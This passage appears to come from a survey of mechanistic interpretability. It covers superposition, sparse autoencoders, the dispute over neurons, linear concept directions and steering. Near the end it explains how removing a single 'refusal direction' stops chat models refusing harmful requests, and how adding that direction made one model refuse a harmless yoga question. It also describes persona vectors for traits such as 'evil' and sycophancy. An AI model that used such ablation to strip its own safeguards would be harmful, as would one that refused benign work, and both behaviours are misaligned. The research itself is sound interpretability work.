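In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, positive or negative, so the space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. If 20 other concepts are active at full strength, they typically shift the reading of a concept by about 0.16, which a threshold can remove. If 700 are active, the shift is about 0.95, almost as large as the signal. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account, describes a small trained network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. It also illustrates interference with an example of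 five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" active together might look like "apple".

If the two dimensions of the toy model are two neurons, the first has an activation of 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so it's polysemantic. But a toy network shows only that superposition can produce such neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a more realistic network, a five-layer language model, on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on any token. These neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Another AI model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to judge whether new examples would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary model's neurons and 50% for guessing.

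Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each new neuron combined the functions of many sparse neurons, about 150 of which accounted for 80% of its associations. One new neuron responded to body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

Compression can therefore turn readable neurons into polysemantic ones. However, the second layer had only an eighth as many neurons as the layer it imitated, so combining the original neurons was almost unavoidable. The experiment does not show that ordinary models need far more concepts than they have neurons.

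### The early evidence against neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how few neurons real language models use to represent a concept. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from activations, and limited each probe to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does nearly as well as one with many neurons, a single neuron carries most of the information about the concept that the probes can detect. They probed for more than 100 properties, such as the language of a text or the part of speech of a word, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

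In the early layers, identifying a compound such as "social security" took a combination of several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. The pattern of weights suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers used substantially more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, however, some neurons each seemed to represent one broad property, such as whether the text was Python code.

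Gurnee and colleagues did not think they could prove that any neuron represents exactly one thing, partly because the answer depends on the comparison texts. A probe trained to distinguish politicians from random words may select a neuron for people in general. If the comparison texts contain only other people, it may select a neuron for anything political. The same difficulty affects recent claims that individual neurons cleanly represent one thing.

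Attempts to describe neurons in words mostly failed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls two results from 2023. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

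### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to recover the directions that the neurons mix together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this with a dictionary of vectors that is much longer than the activation vector x. It first computes how much of each dictionary entry to use, then adds the entries up:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

The columns of W₂ are the dictionary entries, and f holds the amount of each. In the original version, training minimises

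loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the amounts in f).

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction of x, and the second penalises using many entries. A common newer version keeps only the K largest amounts and sets the others to zero, so it can drop the second term. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the dictionary entries were rated substantially easier to interpret than the neurons, on the same 14-point scale.

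But the loss rewards short, accurate descriptions, which may not match the concepts the model uses. In the toy network, when A and B are both active, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. Describing it as A plus B takes two entries with an amount of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary had a fourth entry that pointed along (0.5, 0.87), that entry alone could describe the vector, and the penalty would be λ. If A and B often occur together, adding this entry can lower the loss, so training may create it even though the network has only three concepts.

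Researchers have observed two related problems in real dictionaries. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces an entry with several narrower ones, so the list of concepts depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. In absorption, a general entry stops being active wherever a narrower entry covers the case. For example, an entry for words that begin with S might be inactive on "snake" because the entry for "snake" includes the S direction. A researcher who relied on the general entry would miss those cases.

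Reconstruction error is a more basic fault. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the damage from replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. Even with the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit means inserting SAEs at several layers, which may do more damage.

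The sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues also allows a direct test of SAEs, because each MLP output is the sum of eight known vectors. They gave an SAE the correct number of dictionary entries and the correct sparsity, but the average cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest entry was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, reached 0.709.

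Readable entries are not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that SAEs, like several other methods, can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that SAEs can also find interpretable directions without superposition, so their success does not prove that superposition occurs.

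Dictionary entries that reflect the model's own structure should at least reappear when a researcher retrains the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. In the largest pair, where each transcoder had about a million entries, only 22,000 entries had a close match in the other transcoder. Nearly half of these also matched a single neuron. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

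They also compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to tiny changes in the input. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of response, a transcoder scored about 0.3. The entries that matched neurons scored about 0.3 alone, while all the other entries together scored only about 0.05. So the parts of the dictionary that best reflected the layer's computation were largely copies of its neurons.

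Transcoders did better than neurons on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder entry responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. In another example, Gemma represented "red" with three polysemantic neurons, and transcoder entries that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure how far such concepts function as units in the model itself.

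### The case for returning to neurons

Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits made of neurons were about as compact as circuits made of SAE entries, which weakened the practical case for dictionaries. Cammarata argues more broadly that researchers turned away from neurons because they misread the evidence, including examples that Cammarata helped publish.

One of these was the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In InceptionV1, an early image model, a neuron for cars appeared to spread its signal over neurons for dogs in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car signal in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. This is a serious objection, because superposition requires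 a way to recover the concept. In the toy model, C would be useless if nothing took the dot product with its direction.

Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Neurons were also interpretable in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller models had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger models had a neuron for each kind. If lack of space caused superposition, the smaller models should have mixed more unrelated concepts. These results undercut the original example, but they come from an image model and cannot resolve the dispute for language models.

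For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to neighbouring concepts as it develops. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

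This explanation is plausible for that neuron, but it is hard to refute in general, because a long enough chain of associations can link almost any two things. A cat's face and the front of a car, for example, both have two bright round shapes side by side. To rule out invented links like this, raters would have to judge real and randomly assembled groups of texts without knowing which were which.

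Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on how many weak activations the raters include and on what they count as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated to ships because the researchers' tool considered only the preceding text. They later noticed that the next word was often "boat".

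Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, provide more systematic measurements from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, or experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They first tested sparsity by keeping, for each token, the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and setting the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. For example, a loss of 2.0 would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

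To find out what each neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

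Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways.

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers removed the neuron and inserted these predictions instead, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at best repair.
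- A model wrote new text from the description. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is the most impressive, because a vague description would be unlikely to produce such extreme activations. The 95% figure is less informative, since random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "mentions Colorado" easily distinguishes news about Denver from a soup recipe, but may not distinguish it from news about Utah. Accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages. The judge will find 95 of the 100 active passages, but will also wrongly pick out about 5,000 others.

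Shone and Dunlap look instead at what neurons contribute to the output. They respond to three objections: that one neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts involve many neurons.

The first objection may be misleading, because unrelated inputs can require the same output, as with the neuron for "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

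This is evidence against one form of superposition, in which a neuron's output vector mixes two unrelated concepts. Because that vector is fixed, such a neuron would tend to affect both concepts whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted effect. But a method that examines one neuron at a time could miss a concept that hundreds of neurons each carry very weakly. The method also doesn't explain what activates a neuron, so a researcher could know that a neuron promotes "John" without knowing when it will do so.

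Shone and Dunlap answered the second objection by moving the outputs of neurons to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so researchers can compare neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap largely accept the third objection, but argue that a fact spread over many related neurons is still readable.

### Weak activations, routers and test data

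The best evidence for neurons as the right unit comes from their strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how clearly the texts that activate one unit differ from those that activate others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder entries on the texts that activated them most strongly, but their scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder entries' scores when the texts came from the whole range of activations.

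*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept are polysemantic, but that different concepts activate them in largely separate ranges. A moderate activation might therefore indicate a second concept rather than a faint version of the first.

Goodfire answers that removing almost all the weak activations does little harm. However, the average loss over ordinary text can hide serious damage to a rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour depends on one token in 1,000, and the removal raises the loss on that token from 2 to 10. The model has practically lost the behaviour, but its average loss has risen by only 0.008, or 0.4%.

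The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are significantly less polysemantic than those in ordinary (dense) models. It attributes this to the router sending each expert only a restricted range of tokens. A neuron that would respond to both cooking and chemistry will seem to respond only to cooking if its expert never receives tokens about chemistry.

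inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by replacing the router's groups with those of k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items. The neurons then looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the effect comes from sorting the tokens. Neither was the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, in which the router's choice depends much less on the token itself. The concern is therefore reasonable, but nobody has confirmed it for that model.

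The sparsity figure also leaves out one expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. By inneratom-ai's count, including it raises the share of active neurons kept under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of layer by layer, lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%. The number of neurons per token rose with model size in Gemma 3 and in the other three dense families tested, though only 1.4-fold in Granite. These figures make models look less sparse than Goodfire's headline number suggests, but they do not show that the neurons are unreadable.

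The choice of texts matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so tests on familiar text are too easy. The post proposes several harder kinds of text:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random strings of words
- rare tokens that cause strange behaviour
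- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- attempts to get around a model's safety training

Even if every neuron were readable, it could be hard to explain how they work together. Arora and colleagues counted 257 neurons on the Dallas question, but a list describing each one would not explain how the model reaches "Austin". The list would presumably be much longer for a behaviour such as deception over a long conversation.

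Some researchers have become less interested in explaining a model completely. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not express in words. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change, including the need to investigate incidents with current models, and these do not favour either side in the dispute over neurons.

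### What would settle the dispute

Tigges and colleagues name three findings that would have counted against neurons as the right unit. Individual neurons might rarely have had an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions were meaningful. Their strongest activations might have occurred on texts that no short description could cover. Or the descriptions might have been too imprecise to predict when and how strongly neurons activate. In one model, they found none of these, so the obvious next step is to repeat the tests on dense models, using closely related texts instead of random ones.

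According to Cammarata, researchers still lack a clear example of a circuit in which a network stores a concept across unrelated neurons and a later neuron recovers it. One such example in a language model would show that superposition occurs there, but showing that it is the main reason neurons are polysemantic would take many.

The case for dictionaries would be stronger if they contained entries that reappear after retraining, match the layer's own computation and do not correspond to single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend focusing on entries with the first two properties. In one type of transcoder, they found a substantial number of recurring entries that were not copies of neurons, but they have not yet worked out what those entries represent.

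inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure with a separate labelling study. The outcome will depend on whether raters see weak activations as well as strong ones, and on how they decide that two uses of a neuron are related. The test that testingthewaters proposes avoids this problem, because it does not require anyone to count concepts. It asks whether an explanation based on neurons predicts the model's behaviour in a new situation better than simply reading the prompt does. Researchers could apply the same test to dictionary entries.

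## The hypothesis that concepts are directions

Both sides of the dispute over neurons look for directions, since a neuron adds multiples of its output vector to the residual stream and every entry in an SAE's dictionary is also a vector. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The term spread after Elhage and colleagues used it in their 2022 work on superposition. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

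### Adding concepts and scaling them

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reduces the hypothesis to two rules.

1. Combining concepts means adding vectors. If one vector represents "plural" and another represents "French", their sum represents "plural and French".
2. Intensity is length. A longer vector in the same direction represents more of the same concept, such as warmer praise.

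An activation vector then has the form

activation = b + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …,

where d₁ is the direction of the first concept, x₁ is its intensity, and b is a constant vector.

A model could break the addition rule by representing "plural and French" with a vector unrelated to those for "plural" and "French". It could break the scaling rule by using a vector of length 1 for Monday and one of length 2 in the same direction for Tuesday. Both rules allow a concept to take up several dimensions. Olah considers the rules more important than the number of dimensions, because most interpretability methods would need little change if some concepts took up several dimensions, but would need rethinking if addition and scaling failed.

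The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how many concepts it covers. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, in which models represent some or many concepts as directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all or nearly all concepts this way. Smith thought the evidence supported the weak form well, but that even many examples of concepts represented as directions would do little to establish the strong form. Smith later became more confident that the strong form is wrong, especially versions in which every direction also has a single meaning.

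Researchers have reported several exceptions to the strong form, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. One exception would refute the claim that all concepts are directions, but not the claim that nearly all are. The weak form is even harder to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can always reply that a concept that fails the test was not one of the "some".

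### Where the idea came from, and why it might be true

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found regularities in the word vectors of recurrent language models. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector near "queen".

How often this works depends on the words. Lee and colleagues cite results in which GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

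Nobody has fully explained why training should produce linear structure. One explanation is that a token's logit is a dot product, so the last layer has to arrange its vectors so that dot products can separate them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) develops this into a theoretical argument that the output rule and the standard training loss together favour linear structure. However, the argument applies only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers.

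Another explanation is that models can use directions with little computation. Every neuron begins by taking a dot product with the stream, so it can detect a concept stored as a direction in one step. This is plausible for every layer, but Lee and colleagues describe it as largely speculative.

A third possibility is that linear structure reflects how often words occur together in the training text. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which a linear map could turn the vector for a country into the vector for its capital, but the same approach failed for companies and their chief executives. Countries and their capitals occur together much more often in the training text. This is a correlation, and frequency may not be the only cause.

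### Why reading and steering need different vectors

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the hypothesis precise for the last layer. Let s be the final vector that the model multiplies with the unembedding, and let u(word) be a word's unembedding vector. The rule for turning logits into probabilities gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = s · [u(queen) − u(king)].

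Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king/queen and man/woman for gender. The concept has a linear representation if the differences between the paired words' unembedding vectors all point in the same direction, r. The log-odds of the female word over the male word are then a positive multiple of s · r for every pair, where s is the model's final hidden state. A larger component of s along r therefore makes the female word more likely relative to the male word.

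Steering requires a vector v that changes this preference when added to s, but leaves unrelated concepts alone. Suppose r′ is the direction for changing an English word into a French one. Then v must satisfy

v · r > 0 and v · r′ = 0.

For example, let r = (1, 0) and r′ = (1, 1), and suppose the differences between words equal these vectors exactly. Adding r to s raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it does the same for the French word "roi" over "king". Adding v = (1, −1) also raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The best vector for reading a concept is therefore a poor vector for steering it unless the directions of unrelated concepts are perpendicular.

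Under some assumptions about how concepts vary across the vocabulary, Park and colleagues can convert one vector into the other:

v = C⁻¹r,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. If C had the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), this formula would turn (1, 0) into (1, −1), as required. It amounts to replacing the ordinary dot product with one that makes unrelated concepts perpendicular. The choice matters because training does not determine the angles between these vectors. One can stretch the unembedding vectors and compress s to match, and every probability stays the same.

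In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, plurals, translation and the relation between countries and their capitals, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. Their finding that unrelated concepts are perpendicular under the new dot product is weaker evidence than it seems, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern practically everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict it. This criticism doesn't affect the more basic finding that the differences between paired words share a direction.

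### Four ways to find a direction

Outside the last layer there are no paired word vectors to subtract, so researchers estimate directions from activations. They mostly use four methods.

- Difference in means. Average the activations on texts with the concept, and subtract the average on texts without it.
- Logistic probe. Find the vector w and constant c for which 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + c))) best predicts whether activation x comes from a text with the concept.
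- Principal component analysis. Find the direction along which the activations vary most. This method needs no labels.
- Gradient training. Insert a vector into the running model and adjust it until the output changes as intended. Distributed alignment search is one version.

The first three can disagree. Suppose, for example, that a model with two-dimensional activations represents sentiment along (1, 0) and topic along (0.6, 0.8), and that topic varies five times as much as sentiment.

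| Review | Activation |
|---|---|
| Positive, about food | (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4) |
| Positive, about a film | (1, 0) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2, −4) |
| Negative, about food | (−1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 4) |
| Negative, about a film | (−1, 0) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−4, −4) |

The positive reviews average (1, 0) and the negative ones average (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0), which points exactly along the sentiment direction. But this direction classifies these reviews poorly, because the negative food review has a component of 2 along it and the positive film review has a component of −2.

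A logistic probe would learn the direction (0.8, −0.6). Both positive reviews have a component of 0.8 along this direction and both negative reviews have −0.8, so the probe classifies all four correctly. The direction equals 1.25 times the sentiment direction minus 0.75 times the topic direction, and the subtraction cancels the effect of topic on the classification. Because of that subtraction, adding the probe's direction to an activation would also push the text from food towards films. The first principal component is about (0.62, 0.79), which is almost exactly the topic direction.

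Difference in means works in this example only because the topics are balanced. If all the positive reviews were about food and all the negative ones about films, the difference would be (8, 8), and most of that difference would come from topic.

### How well directions detect and steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, it used 72 texts that expressed the concept, written by another AI model, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model.

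The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. To test steering, Wu and colleagues added the vector to the Gemma model's activations while it followed general instructions. A judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. They chose the strength of each vector using half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

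| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting here means asking a model in words to detect the concept or include it. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, uses gradient training to find a single direction for both detection and steering.

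The logistic probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering vectors, as the two-dimensional example would suggest. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection, so much of the task can apparently be solved from vocabulary alone, which makes the detection scores less impressive.

No direction steered the models as well as a prompt did. ReFT-r1 came close in the smaller model at the earlier layer tested, scoring 0.633 against 0.698 for prompting. In the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at best. These scores measure how well a direction controls text, so a low score doesn't show that the model represents the concept in some other way.

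The SAE result depended partly on automatic labels, which often describe individual words and miss broader concepts. When Wu and colleagues also used the labelled texts to choose a better SAE entry for each concept, detection rose to 0.917 but steering did not improve. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, raised the steering score close to LoRA's by selecting and labelling entries differently, though that would still leave SAEs well behind prompting.

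### The sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues (2023) studied sentiment in more depth than AxBench gives any of its many concepts. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. A revised version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), adds results for Gemma, Qwen and StableLM.

They built short film reviews from a template with one adjective and one verb, either both positive or both negative, and left the verdict for the model to complete. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and used these activations to find a direction with each of five methods, the four above and k-means, which sorts activations into two groups without labels. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. Difference in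 means and the logistic probe gave almost identical directions, presumably because these prompts differ in little besides sentiment.

The sentiment direction also picked out sentiment in text unlike the prompts used to find it. Tigges and colleagues found such a direction in Pythia-1.4B from 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, and its extreme values still made sense on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The component along this direction also reflects context. At "fail" in "You never fail", it is negative in GPT-2 small's first layers and becomes positive a few layers later. The sign changed this way in 26 of 27 similar examples.

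The 47.0% shift in answers on real film reviews, described earlier, came from the gradient-trained direction in Pythia-1.4B. The logistic probe's direction shifted the answers by 30.8%, and the difference-in-means direction shifted them by 27.5%. When Tigges and colleagues let gradient training use two or three dimensions, the effect on real reviews fell to 42.8% and 35.9% respectively, although it stayed at about 110% on the template sentences. The additional dimensions seem to have fitted peculiarities of the templates, so this test provides no evidence that one direction was too few.

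They tested whether Pythia-2.8B needs the direction by replacing the component along it with its average at every token and layer. They used short reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | none |
| Random directions, all tokens | over 99% | under 1% |
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% | −71% |
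| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | −18% |
| Whole residual stream, commas only | 81% | −17% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so removing one direction eliminated 38 of the 50 percentage points above chance. On longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 100% to 57%. Accuracy stayed above chance in both cases, so the model must also use something other than that direction.

The last two rows show that the model stores sentiment at commas, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. Removing the one direction at the commas did about as much damage as replacing the whole vector, so almost all the information there that mattered for this task lay along that direction.

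Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation and studied it with short stories. In one, Jack loves parties and Carl hates them, both are invited to a gala, and the model has to complete "Jack feels very" with "excited" or "nervous". Patching in information from a story with the preferences reversed changed the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the phrases, such as "Jack loves parties", changed it by 38%, and patching only the commas and full stops changed it by 37%, about half of the full effect.

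The effect of the full stops, relative to that of the phrases, grew with distance. It was 0.29 times as large when the final sentence followed soon after the preferences, and 1.15 times as large after 22 tokens of irrelevant text. Some attention heads also copy the preference to the repeated name "Jack" near the end of the story, and later heads read it from there. In GPT-2 small, the word "movie" collects the sentiment of a review in a similar way. An experiment that patched only the emotional words would miss all of these routes.

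Tigges and colleagues suspect that sentiment could split into more specific kinds, and that they may have found only what those kinds have in common. The model can also be described either as having one direction from negative to positive or as having a separate direction for each. If x represents how emotional a word is and y represents its sentiment, then x + y represents positive words and x − y represents negative ones, and either pair can be calculated from the other.

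### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They used patching to locate the relevant activations, which were at the end of the statement, including the full stop. This is consistent with the summarising that Tigges and colleagues found.

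The directions became more general in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction.

For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark learned a direction from statements about cities and their negations, then applied it to statements about Spanish vocabulary. The prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third for the model to label. They added the direction to the activations of false statements and scored the change on the same scale as activation patching, so a score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97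 when subtracted from true ones. The logistic probe's direction scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the probe classified the statements about as accurately as difference in means did. Marks and Tegmark attribute the gap to the same kind of interference as in the two-dimensional example. In the largest model the gap was smaller, and the logistic probe was slightly better at making the model label true statements FALSE.

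Truth is hard to separate from plausibility. As a control, Marks and Tegmark learned a direction from non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings. It classified true and false statements poorly overall, and worse than chance where the false statement is the more natural one, such as "Paris is not in France". The truth directions therefore capture something besides plausibility. Yet in the causal test, the plausibility direction still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so this test can't show which of the two the model was using. None of the experiments can distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

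### Several claims under one name

The studies above support different claims. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish four.

- Displacement: changing the concept moves the activation by the same vector each time. Word analogies and difference in means rely on this.
- Decoding: the dot product with some vector reveals the concept. Probes test this.
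- Superposition: an activation is a sum of many concept vectors. SAEs assume this.
- Subspace: a concept occupies a subspace, possibly with several dimensions.

A displacement and a probe are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. Suppose an engineer doubles the first entry of every activation and adjusts the later weights so that the model still computes the same function. A displacement of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a probe of (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same reading. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8. A high cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector may therefore depend on the coordinates. The "group action" of the title specifies which changes of coordinates should leave a claim intact.

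The claim that a model stores concepts linearly is separate from the claim that they can be read linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, note that if only k of m possible concepts are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k × log(m/k) is enough to store them, provided the decoder can be nonlinear. Linear reading, which requires a dot product to recover each concept, is a stronger condition.

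Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the model, layer, concept and data for every claim, and whether it concerns how the model forms a representation or how it uses one. The choice of concept alone can reverse a result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at classifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% when classifying whether the piece belonged to the player about to move.

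Yao and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues. That study makes a model refuse by adding a difference-in-means vector to its activations, and the vector's length affects the result. It stops the model refusing by removing the activations' component along that vector, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both interventions work, but they test different claims about the "single direction" behind refusal.

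## Directions that change how a model behaves

Most of the directions described so far represent properties of a text, such as its sentiment or whether a statement is true, but refusal is a tendency of the model itself. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions gave one direction that passed both causal tests. Removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

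By the definitions used earlier, the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal on the prompts tested. It is not necessarily the only such direction, and later studies report several. The yoga example also doesn't show what the direction represents. The model might refuse because the added vector represents refusal, or because the vector makes an ordinary request look harmful to the model.

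### From a description of a trait to a vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the difference-in-means method to character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. A researcher only has to describe the trait in words. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure.

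1. Another language model turns the description into pairs of opposite instructions. For the trait "evil", one pair in *Steering at the Source* (2026) tells the model either to show malice and cause suffering or to be ethical and support people's wellbeing.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. With 20 questions and five versions of the instruction, this gives 100 answers for each side.
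3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that miss either threshold.
4. For each remaining answer, the researcher averages the residual stream over the answer's tokens at one layer. The persona vector is the difference in means between the two sides.

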